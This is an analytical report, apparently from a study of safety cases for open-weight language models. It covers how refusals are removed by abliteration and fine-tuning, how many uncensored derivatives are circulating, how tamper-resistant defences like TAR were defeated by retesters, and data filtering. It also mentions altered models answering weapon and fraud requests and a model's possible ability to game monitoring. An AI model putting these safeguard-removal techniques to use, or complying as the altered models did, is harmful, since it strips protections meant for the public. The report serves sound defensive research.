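For an open-weight model, assume that the first break is permanent. If breaks arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−λt), so the chance that the model is exposed by then is 1 − e^(−λt). Adding this up over a period of T years gives the expected exposure:

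∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = T − (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

With λ = 4 and T = 3, the safeguards hold for about three months on average, which leaves attackers about 2.75 of the three years.

To match the served model's 11 weeks, the open-weight model would need a break rate of about 0.05 a year, or one break in twenty years, which is about 80 times lower. The chance of any break during the three years could be at most about 14%. The same limit applies to longer periods, so the yearly rate would have to be even lower. Over ten years, it would have to be about 0.015 breaks a year.

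The comparison depends heavily on how quickly the provider repairs each break. The figures below are for a served model that still has four breaks a year.

| Average time to repair | Share of time exposed | Exposure in three years | Yearly break rate an open-weight model would need to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.1% | 12 days | 0.007 |
| One week | 7.1% | 11 weeks | 0.05 |
| One month | 25% | 9 months | 0.2 |

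A provider that took the full month Clymer and colleagues allow for each repair would thus leave its model exposed a quarter of the time, and would lose much of the advantage of keeping the weights.

In this calculation, moderate improvements to an open-weight model's safeguards do little to reduce expected exposure. If the developer cuts the rate from four breaks a year to one, expected exposure falls only from 2.75 years to about 2.05. Large reductions require safeguards strong enough that a break is unlikely at any point in the period.

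### What the calculation assumes

The calculation overstates the risk by treating a break as complete and immediately available to every attacker, when many jailbreaks are partial or remain private. It also understates the risk by treating each repair as fully effective. Finally, it assumes a constant break rate, but a new model may attract a burst of attacks that later dies down, or a new technique may defeat many models at once.

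Using the same break rate for both models probably makes the open-weight one look safer than it is, because attackers can also retrain it. How long safeguards survive retraining has to be measured. But a higher break rate would not change the result much, because 2.75 years is already most of the period. Even with one break a week, the figure could rise only to about 2.98 years.

The assumption that most favors the served model is that its provider notices every break. Bengio and colleagues conclude that monitoring can catch some undesired behavior but has substantial limitations. If the provider never finds one break in twenty, and each of those stays open for the rest of the three years, missed breaks occur at a rate of 0.2 a year and have the same effect as permanent ones. The served model's expected exposure rises from 11 weeks to about 47. An open-weight model could then match it with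 a break rate about 16 times lower than the served model's, rather than 80 times lower. The provider would see only the breaks it had repaired and would believe that its model was exposed about 7% of the time. Routine updates might fix some of the missed breaks by accident, so the served model's actual exposure could be less than 47 weeks.

The harm from exposure also depends on how long an attack takes. An attacker who needs months gains little from a single week's access, although they keep any answers they have already obtained. For such slow attacks, dividing 2.75 years by 11 weeks probably understates the benefit of repair, because one long opening lets an attacker finish what several short ones would interrupt. But if a few answers can cause serious damage, a week may be enough, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem even for served models.

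## Refusal training and dispositions when anyone can retrain the model

Refusals are the only protection in the safeguards case by Clymer and colleagues that is contained in the weights file. The others run on the provider's computers or depend on its dealings with users, so someone who downloads the model can run it without those protections.

### What remains after the download

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways developers can safeguard a model: limit what it can do, train it to behave well, control it from outside with filters and monitors, or restrict who may use it. Publishing the weights removes the last two, but limits on what the model knows can survive. If the model has dangerous knowledge, its trained behavior is the only built-in protection left. Tse and colleagues therefore treat the remaining risk of an open release as depending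 largely on whether safety training survives further training.

Tse and colleagues note that external filters still prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give companies a starting point for their own safety systems. If a developer shows that its filter blocks nearly all dangerous requests, that is good evidence that the filter will work at a school or hosting company that leaves it on, but no evidence that it will stop a novice who wants to build a weapon and can delete the filter.

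Tests of resistance to jailbreaks have a similar limit. In July 2026, NIST (2026) published an evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. The model appeared potentially more robust to jailbreaks and agent hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models tested. But the evaluation covered only prompt-based attacks, and NIST notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are. The jailbreak result is therefore useful to a company choosing a model for its customers, but nearly irrelevant to what a hostile user could do with the weights.

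### Why refusals are shallow

Casper and colleagues note that a model acquires most of its core knowledge during pre-training, the initial stage of learning to predict text. Developers later train the model to refuse, using far fewer examples. Once the model declines, the training algorithm has no error left to correct, so it can leave the underlying knowledge in the weights. The model can still produce the dangerous answer, and would do so without the refusal.

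Arditi and colleagues (2024) traced refusal to a single "direction", a consistent pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies refusals. Suppressing this pattern makes the model answer requests it used to decline, while its other abilities stay largely the same. Dombrowski and colleagues call this method refusal ablation, and hobbyists call it "abliteration". Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic applied it to a more recent Z.AI model, GLM-5.3, and found that the altered version refused less but still performed most normal tasks.

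The weakness has been publicly known since at least 2023, when Qi and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* According to Toh and Jain's summary, fine-tuning on either a few hostile examples or harmless data degraded a model's safety training. They also cite work from the same year in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Casper and colleagues point out that several such experiments used the fine-tuning services of hosted models, so the fragility comes from how developers train refusals rather than from open release.

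The finding about harmless data matters most to people with no bad intentions. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model on thousands of ordinary customer questions with helpful answers. Because every example trains the model to answer and none reinforces its refusals, some refusals may weaken. This explanation is plausible but not established, though Tse and colleagues treat the effect itself as one of the main accident risks of open weights. The company may never notice, because it tests how well the model answers customers and has no reason to check whether it still refuses questions about explosives.

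### Ten minutes and no specialist hardware

Removing refusals used to require some expertise. In May 2026, journalists at the Financial Times used a free tool to strip them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the investigation as republished by The Irish Times. The Financial Times and the AI safety company Alice also put dangerous requests to altered models. A version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about dispersing a toxic gas indoors and wrote code to steal credit card details. The tests show that the models complied, but whether the answers would have helped an attacker depends on how much knowledge the models contain.

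The tool's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and he has an interest in the tool's success. If his claim about Gemma 4 is right, the evidence that the model refuses dangerous requests applied to every copy for at most 90 minutes.

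Google replied that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. A person close to Meta said that the company assesses a model's capabilities before release and withholds versions that pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Basing safety on capability limits, as the person close to Meta described, is sounder than relying on refusals when refusals are this easy to remove.

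NPR reported later the same month that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024 (carried by WXXI News as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told NPR that the work once required a senior data scientist but that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it.

Other researchers have counted altered models differently. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) looked for "uncensored" models of every kind among more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) separated the original altered models from compressed copies that other people had made to run on ordinary computers.

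| Source of the count | What it covers | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Uncensored models, all methods | To March 2025 | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | Original altered models | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of altered models | January 2024 to March 2026 | 8,164 |
| NPR, in WXXI News | Abliterated models listed on Hugging Face | May 2026 | Over 6,000 |
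| The toolmaker, in The Irish Times | Models made with one tool | To May 2026 | Over 3,500 |

The numbers are not comparable and should not be added together. 10a Labs counts repositories (pages from which people download a model), so two entries may contain the same weights. Its figures still allow a rough check on the toolmaker's claim. They imply that about 1,500 new originals appeared between the tool's release in November 2025 and early March 2026, and that about 800 of them were made with the tool. The toolmaker's 3,500 may include repackaged copies, models that 10a Labs missed, and many models made later in the spring.

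The growth in altered models is clearer than their exact number. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original altered models per month before the tool appeared and about 338 per month afterwards. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

Much less is known about what people do with these models, because they run on private computers. NPR describes the evidence as anecdotal. It includes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model, and a user of a cybercrime forum who recommended the tool to someone planning scam calls. NPR also reports legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and simulating terrorist plots for the police. Weidmann argues in defence that a few large companies should not decide what everyone else may ask. This is a serious argument about who should control information,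 but in making it he concedes that anyone who wants to remove a model's refusals can do so.

### One alteration serves many users

An unskilled person can usually download a version of a model that someone more skilled has already altered. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and stress that the first group can do this.

For a developer estimating risk, this means that the difficulty of removing refusals matters mainly for the first person who succeeds. Suppose n people are able to do it, and each independently has a small probability q of doing so and publishing the result. The chance that at least one of them does is

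1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 500 such people and a 1% chance for each, the probability that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. Making the task harder helps only if it reduces n or q enormously. For popular models, the calculation is no longer needed, given the thousand or so accounts that 10a Labs found.

In the safeguards case by Clymer and colleagues, E(r) is the time a novice spends evading protections to get r answers, and it normally rises with each further answer. A novice who uses a copy of the model altered to stop refusing spends time only on finding and downloading it, so E(r) is a small constant regardless of the number of answers. A red team might have needed weeks to get the same answers from the original model, but that measurement doesn't apply to someone who uses the altered copy instead.

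Repackaging makes altered models hard to remove. 10a Labs calculates that people repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, on separate accounts and in several formats, so deleting the first upload leaves the copies available. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of those accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models, since the data was collected. A platform could take down a large share of the copies by acting against a few accounts, but a determined user would need to find only one remaining copy.

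The rapid growth in altered models may therefore also add less risk than it seems to. The tenth uncensored version of the same model gives an attacker almost nothing that the first did not. The danger of removing a model's refusals also depends on the knowledge the model already contains, and many of these models are small. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of the entries have between three and eight billion parameters.

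### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, built their toolkit to measure this. For each model they estimate its "effective dangerous capabilities", which they define as

D = A × C

where A is the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects and C is the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is the value of D after someone removes the safeguards minus its value before. A model that knows a great deal but always refuses has a D of zero, and so does a model that answers everything but is always wrong.

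The team measures accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions themselves are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The toolkit also takes whichever of the four options the model rates most probable as its answer, even when the model would have refused to reply. The team measures compliance with a separate set of 1,111 openly harmful requests, which it generated with another AI model. An automatic judge decides whether each reply complies.

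They then remove the safeguards, by refusal ablation or by fine-tuning, and test again. They fine-tune either on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or on harmless conversations, which simulates a company weakening a model by accident. Finally, they ask trivia questions to check whether the alteration has damaged the model's ordinary answers.

Across Meta's Llama 3 models, from one billion to 405 billion parameters, accuracy on biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy but greatly increased compliance with dangerous requests. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of these requests, while the altered models complied with up to 95%. The gap between the original and altered models therefore grew with model size, and the same pattern appeared in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family.

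The original models, with one exception, had a D below 0.05 at every size. Larger models knew more but also refused more reliably, so a developer who tested only the original models would see D stay roughly flat as size increased and might conclude that the larger models were no more dangerous. When the toolkit came out in July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

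The absolute values of D are less informative than the trend, because a model that guesses at random on four-option questions and always complies would score 0.25. Correcting accuracy for guessing with the usual formula, (A − 0.25) / 0.75, gives 0.40 for the smallest Llama model and 0.80 for the largest. By this measure, knowledge doubles from the smallest model to the largest, and the uncorrected product understates how much danger grows with size.

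Multiplying A by C also assumes that models are as accurate on the harmful questions as on the harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions. Multiple-choice accuracy is also a poor measure of the practical help a novice would need in a laboratory. The toolkit provides much better evidence that refusals conceal capability than of how dangerous that capability is.

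The experiments also have narrower limits. The team had to fine-tune the largest model in a compressed form and could not apply refusal ablation to it, so the trend at the largest size depends on fine-tuning alone. Fine-tuning lowered trivia scores by 10 to 30 percentage points, which makes the model less useful to an attacker, but the drop was smaller in larger models, and refusal ablation caused almost no drop. None of the models had safeguards designed to resist retraining, and a model with them might show a smaller gap.

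### Dispositions in derivatives

Besides training a model to refuse, developers may train it to be honest, follow its instructions, stay within its assigned task and avoid volunteering dangerous ideas. Their evidence for these dispositions applies only to the weights they tested.

A sizeable share of model downloads is probably for modified versions whose behavior the original developer has never observed. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads on Hugging Face to models made by supervised fine-tuning of another model, and a further 16% to models made by continued pre-training. Some of these are probably the original developers' own finished versions, which they did test.

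Toh and Jain argue that an evaluation of an original model does not transfer to its derivatives, and that the gap between the model evaluated and the models people use widens with each generation. They do not test this themselves. Their evidence comes from experiments on removing safety training, so it applies most directly to refusals, and extending it to other dispositions is an inference. That inference has some support. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which Dombrowski and colleagues cite, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave broadly. If narrow training can have broad effects, a developer cannot assume that a derivative made for tax advice is as honest as the original model.

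Removing refusals may also change the effects of a model's other dispositions. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US research consortium on terrorism, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a plan to build a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm. He worries more about this encouragement than about the information. A likely explanation is that the developer had trained the model to be warm and supportive, which was harmless as long as the model declined such requests. Removing the refusals would then extend that warmth to situations for which it was never meant, without anyone adding a malicious disposition.

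Evidence about a derivative's dispositions can exist, but someone other than the original developer has to produce it, separately for each derivative. Toh and Jain slightly overstate the problem when they say that no mechanism exists for evaluating derivatives before people use them. A company that fine-tunes a model can test the result before deploying it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, as Tse and colleagues describe it, anyone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But smaller changes don't meet that threshold, and a hobbyist who uploads an uncensored model is unlikely to publish a careful study of its honesty.

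### Two kinds of evidence with one point of failure

A safety case often looks stronger when it combines different kinds of evidence. For example, a developer might argue that a model will not help a novice make a weapon because it refuses direct requests (safeguard evidence) and does not propose dangerous steps on its own when a request is vague (disposition evidence). If each argument had a 10% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be only 1%.

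The failures are probably not independent, because a refusal is itself a trained disposition. Both protections come from the same kind of training and sit in the same weights, so one round of fine-tuning can damage both. Let R be the event that the refusals fail and V the event that the model volunteers dangerous steps. Then

P(R and V) = P(R) × P(V | R)

In an altered model, P(R) is close to 1 because someone removed the refusals on purpose, so how well the developer's second line of defence works depends on P(V | R). Tests of the original model cannot be used to estimate P(V | R), because its refusals were intact.

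How closely the two failures are linked depends on how the person altered the model. Refusal ablation is meant to leave responses to harmless requests unchanged, and the good trivia scores suggest that it largely does, so many ordinary dispositions may survive it. Fine-tuning is less targeted and can change more of the model's behavior, especially if the training examples reward eager compliance with any request. The developer would learn more from testing dispositions after each kind of alteration than from further tests of the original, because the results would show how much the second protection adds.

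The provider of a served model has some protection from this shared failure. A filter on its servers is a separate program with its own weights, and an account ban does not depend on any model's behavior, so both can still work if the refusals fail. The developer of an open-weight model has no backup except a limit on what the model can do, so evidence about refusals and evidence about dispositions should not count as two independent reasons to publish.

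### Whether open release makes loss of control more likely

Evidence about a model's dispositions matters for both misuse and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they find "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. One might have expected thousands of untested derivatives to make loss of control more likely.

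Their position has some merit. People who strip refusals from a model usually want it to obey them more, and have no motive to give it aims of its own. Keeping weights private does not prevent harm either. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) mentions a recent breach at Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's models. Refusals then hindered the defenders. Hugging Face said it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate after safeguards on leading American models had stopped them from helping.

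However, Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in the conclusion. The framework also lists as an accident risk the possibility that a base model's ability to game monitoring spreads to every application built on it. Such a flaw comes close to loss of control. Tse and colleagues say they will add loss of control if future evidence shows that open release amplifies it.

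The lack of evidence is a fair objection to the claim that loss of control is a proven added risk of open weights. It helps a developer writing a safety case much less, because a safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe. To claim that derivatives will stay under their users' control, the developer needs positive evidence about how derivatives behave, and tests of the original model are a poor substitute.

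## Safeguards designed to survive retraining

People can remove the refusals from an open-weight model in minutes because refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights. Researchers have tried two main ways to build longer-lasting protections. Some train the finished model further to remove dangerous knowledge or make the model harder to retrain. Others keep dangerous material out of the original training data so that the model never learns it.

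### How to measure durability

The durability of a safeguard is the cost an adversary must pay to restore the behavior it blocks. Let A be the set of all possible changes to a model, and let c(a) be the cost of change a. Then

durability = min { c(a) : a is in A, and a restores the behavior to level b }

where b is a level that the testers choose, such as 60% on a biology test where the unprotected model scores 70%.

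An attack requires training examples, training steps, computation and skill. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples, so the number of steps means little without the batch size. For example, an attack of 1,000 steps with 64 examples each processes 64,000 examples, while one of 10,000 steps with 16 examples each processes 160,000. The second attack takes ten times as many steps but processes only 2.5 times as many examples. Neither number measures how hard it was to collect the examples or choose settings that work.

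The definition uses the minimum because an adversary needs only the successful attack that takes the fewest resources. Testers can try only some of the attacks in A, so they may miss that one. Their tests can therefore overestimate durability but can't underestimate it, provided they measure the resources correctly.

*TamperTest*, a framework for testing open-weight models, tracks a model's behavior throughout fine-tuning and summarizes it in one number, the "tamper resistance integral". Testing only before and after an attack could give the same score to a safeguard that collapses at once and one that weakens slowly, even though an adversary needs more fine-tuning to defeat the second.

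### Training a finished model to resist

The best-known attempt of the first type is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied to a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. They first suppressed its knowledge of a dangerous subject by pushing the internal activity that such text produces towards random noise. An attacker can easily undo this step, so they followed it with a second stage in which the training algorithm repeatedly plays the attacker. The algorithm fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model for 64 steps, measures how far the safeguard has failed, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do worse next time. In simplified notation, it looks for weights θ that minimize

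λ₁ × E[ L_resist(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ × L_keep(θ)

The first term measures how badly the safeguard fails, on average, after a simulated attack. The second measures the damage to the model's ordinary abilities, and the two λ values set how much each term counts.

The choice of L_resist mattered. When the team tried to maximize the attacker's prediction error, the error rose sharply for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. They got better results by training the model to spread its guesses about the next word of a dangerous text as evenly as possible, even after an attack.

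Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, where random guessing scores 25%. The last column covers general-knowledge questions on other subjects.

| Subject | Unprotected model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | Other subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
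| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% to 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% to 56.5% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% to 60.7% |

The same attacks brought biology accuracy back up to between 61% and 66% in models protected by the four rival methods. TAR resisted the attacks better, but it lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which a developer competing for users would find hard to accept.

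The method was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary one. Tamirisa and colleagues also acknowledged that resistance varied against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights, and against some learning rates (the size of each adjustment) that they had not used in training.

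### Why the defence looked stronger than it was

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They mostly used the kinds of attack that the original teams had said their defences could withstand. The version of the TAR paper they examined claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and reported tests with 28 adversaries. The current version claims resistance to hundreds of steps and reports tests with 26 adversaries.

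Qi and colleagues' simplest change was to shuffle the training examples. The original code had fixed their order, so an attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues ran three attacks from the TAR paper five times each, in different random orders. The original team had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought biology accuracy to about 45%. Those figures were within the range of the new results, but the most successful of the five runs exceeded 60% for every attack, close to the unprotected model. *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, likewise found that the same attack could succeed from some starting points and fail from others.

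An adversary can repeat an attack and keep the best copy. If each run succeeds with probability s, the attack takes 1/s runs on average. A defence that stops 70% of runs therefore raises the average to only about 3.3 runs, although a tester who tries the attack once will probably see the defence hold.

Qi and colleagues then looked at why some attacks failed. In the first few steps of fine-tuning, the TAR model produced enormous adjustments, which seemed to ruin the attacker's copy. The researchers made the early steps smaller by raising the learning rate over 100 steps instead of 30, then reduced it gradually, and the attack worked consistently. They suspect that TAR's effect depended on making the start of fine-tuning unstable, and an experienced engineer would probably try to fix that instability without knowing the model had a defence.

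The dangerous knowledge also seems to have stayed in the weights. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on the text it was supposed to retain, which should contain no forbidden material, and its accuracy on the forbidden biology largely returned. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to bring back much of the harmful behavior. If a model regains an ability from data that doesn't teach it, the model probably never lost it. Testers could draw the knowledge out of an early version of the TAR model without any retraining. That version scored at chance in the standard test, but above 45% when the testers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full written answers. The updated version no longer had this weakness but had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

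During development, the original team added new attacks to their tests whenever they found one that broke the current version, so this doesn't mean they tested carelessly. But the procedure biases the final list of attacks. Developers repair the defence after a successful attack and stop when the attacks they know about mostly fail, so the list contains many attacks that the defence has already been modified to resist.

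An average across attacks can hide the few that succeed. Of the 28 adversaries in the version that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 used the same biology dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and both teams found that LoRA got past TAR. Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and the two LoRA attacks raise it to 65%. The average is about 28%, which looks like a nearly perfect defence, but an adversary would use LoRA and get 65%.

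Casper and colleagues also find that researchers across the field often report defences that survive fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But when other teams test these defences, the best resist only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Models whose defences last longer tend to lose general knowledge and fluency. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similarly negative conclusion.

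Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may make attacks harder in some cases. They also think it is worth protecting against accidental damage from fine-tuning on harmless data, but RepNoise failed at this too.

### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

If training a finished model mostly hides what it knows, a developer might do better to prevent it from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). One model learned from unfiltered data, and others from data without most of the text related to biological threats.

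The filter works in two stages. First, a program searches every document for terms on a blocklist that another language model compiled from 24,453 biology papers. About 91.6% of the documents in the main training set contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further screening. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, then screens the rest for documents to exclude. Filtering uses less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, and the whole run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

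The team used the classifier only in the final phase of training, which gives more weight to high-quality and specialist text. In the main phase, they removed every document that the blocklist caught, about one in twelve, though many were harmless. A "strong" version of the filter relied on the blocklist in both phases and removed 9.4% of documents in the final phase, compared with 5% for the "weak" version with the classifier.

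Even so, O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated abilities, including general knowledge, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. This is much better than TAR's loss of 10.6 points, although the two teams used different models and tests.

Scores on the public set of biology questions can overstate what a model knows, because it can get 46% just by choosing the longest answer. The team therefore removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a harder version in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models scored at about chance.

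The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. Two runs changed all the weights and two used LoRA. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, outperforming the post-training defences in the comparison by more than a factor of ten. TAR had failed when fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text left their scores unchanged. The same fine-tuning quickly disabled the main competing defence, circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful material.

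Filtering also did better than training the model on falsehoods. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed these into the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect the rewritten papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

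### How strong the filtering result is

The result is impressive, but O'Brien and colleagues ran the attacks themselves, as the TAR team did. Independent teams produced the figure of several hundred steps for other defences, so comparing it with the 10,000 steps for filtering makes filtering look better than it should. The factor of ten is a fairer comparison because O'Brien and colleagues tested the rival defences under the same conditions. They left out TAR because it required a lot of compute, was delicate and had done badly in earlier tests. They also published their models, so other researchers can look for an attack that needs less compute.

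The models were also fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered one only until it reached 50% on the public biology questions, while the unprotected Llama model in the TAR experiments scored 70.5%. Showing that filtering removes a modest amount of knowledge is easier than showing that it would keep such knowledge out of a leading model. Casper and colleagues, including the two who led *Deep Ignorance*, consider it unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

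An attack of 10,000 steps is small in absolute terms. It used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. The hypothetical novice in the safeguards case by Clymer and colleagues has up to $30,000, enough for about 300 such attacks or for one that uses 90 billion tokens, a sixth as many as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues did not test an attack close to that size. The same number of steps would cost more on a larger model, but the increase would come from the model's size rather than from the safeguard.

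But money may not be the main obstacle. A novice might have the $100 but not know which papers to collect or how to run the training. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier the need for suitable data is. As with refusals, any such barrier would last only until a skilled person published an altered model.

### When the missing information is in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if somebody supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The "closed-book" version gave the model only the question, while the "open-book" version also included the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book questions.

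This matters because people increasingly connect models to search tools. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use it directly, so the model would probably add little. That argument is reasonable for isolated facts but less convincing for a long project, where someone has to know what to search for, recognise a useful paper and combine it with others. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own subjects better than beginners do. A model without knowledge of virology may also search badly, in which case filtering would still help, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

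Circuit breaking partly compensates for this weakness. Adding it to the filtered models stopped them from answering the open-book questions correctly. But fine-tuning the models and also giving them the open-book abstracts defeated every combination of defences. The two protections therefore share a point of failure, as refusals and dispositions do.

### Where filtering may not work

Filtering seems to work best when the dangerous knowledge belongs to a fairly distinct field. Casper and colleagues conclude from several experiments that removing an entire area of science can create a lasting gap in a model's knowledge, while removing a niche topic does not. Filtering is also ineffective against simple tendencies such as toxic language, probably because rudeness requires almost no new knowledge and a capable model can pick it up from very few examples. Filtering can therefore support claims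 about a model's knowledge but does little to support claims about its behavioral tendencies.

Casper and colleagues report that a worst-case study of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss by Wallace and colleagues (2025) found an implementation of data filtering ineffective. Casper and colleagues infer that success may depend on the details of the method. Those details are hard to compare because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computation they spent on filtering. The failure does not refute the *Deep Ignorance* result, but it shows that developers can't assume a model lacks the filtered knowledge without testing the finished model.

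Hacking is probably harder to filter than biology, because defenders also need descriptions of how attackers exploit a software flaw in order to find and repair it. Removing all such text would make the model worse at security work, and perhaps at programming in general, but leaving most of it in might not prevent much misuse. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between harmful and useful abilities as an open question.

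Even a filter that catches every dangerous document might not be enough, because language models can sometimes infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of information. Casper and colleagues note that nobody can yet reliably predict which abilities will emerge from a given training dataset.

### What a developer can claim

Qi and colleagues suggest wording durability claims like the security ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody will ever open it. A similar claim for *Deep Ignorance* would be that its 6.9-billion-parameter models substantially resisted four fine-tuning attacks of up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text, as measured by two multiple-choice biology tests.

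This claim does not cover other kinds of attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that testing only resistance to fine-tuning is incomplete, because people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources and without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues also tested some of these attacks. Directly manipulating internal activity was surprisingly effective against the filtered models on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but not on the harder version.

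Evidence of durability also weakens over time. A published model's durability is the cost of the cheapest known attack that succeeds against it. People discover new attacks, and cheaper computing and better software lower the cost of existing ones, so a developer who measures resistance at $100 today should expect the true figure to be lower in three years.

A developer can allow for this by testing with a far larger budget than today's adversaries are likely to have, and by reporting the most successful attack instead of the average. It should also have the attacks carried out by an independent team that knows how the defence works and can repeat each attempt. If the safeguard still holds, the developer has evidence that restoring the dangerous ability would be expensive for some time. Estimating how long requires a forecast of attack methods and costs, which the test does not provide.

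## Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability

If a model can't do a dangerous task, removing its refusals (by abliteration, for example) won't help anyone who wants the task done. The modified copy will answer every question, but the answers will be wrong or too vague to use. Evidence that a model lacks a capability therefore still holds after the attacks that remove refusals within minutes of an open release. However, this evidence depends on how hard the testers tried. They infer from the model's failures that it lacks the ability, but other people can keep trying with better methods for as long as copies exist.

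### What a failed test measures

A test score depends on the model and on everything the testers used to get a good performance out of it, including prompts, tools, further training and computing power per answer. Researchers call this work elicitation. Let s(e) be the model's score on a dangerous task under elicitation method e. Let E₀ be the methods the testers tried, and E(t) all the methods that anyone has by time t after release. The testers measure

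max { s(e) : e in E₀ }

but the safety claim depends on

max { s(e) : e in E(t) }

The weights are the same in both expressions. The second number can only rise, because people keep adding elicitation methods and rarely lose one. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is only a claim about a testing configuration. It cites the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, which observed that models often fail without tools or supporting software but succeed once testers supply them.

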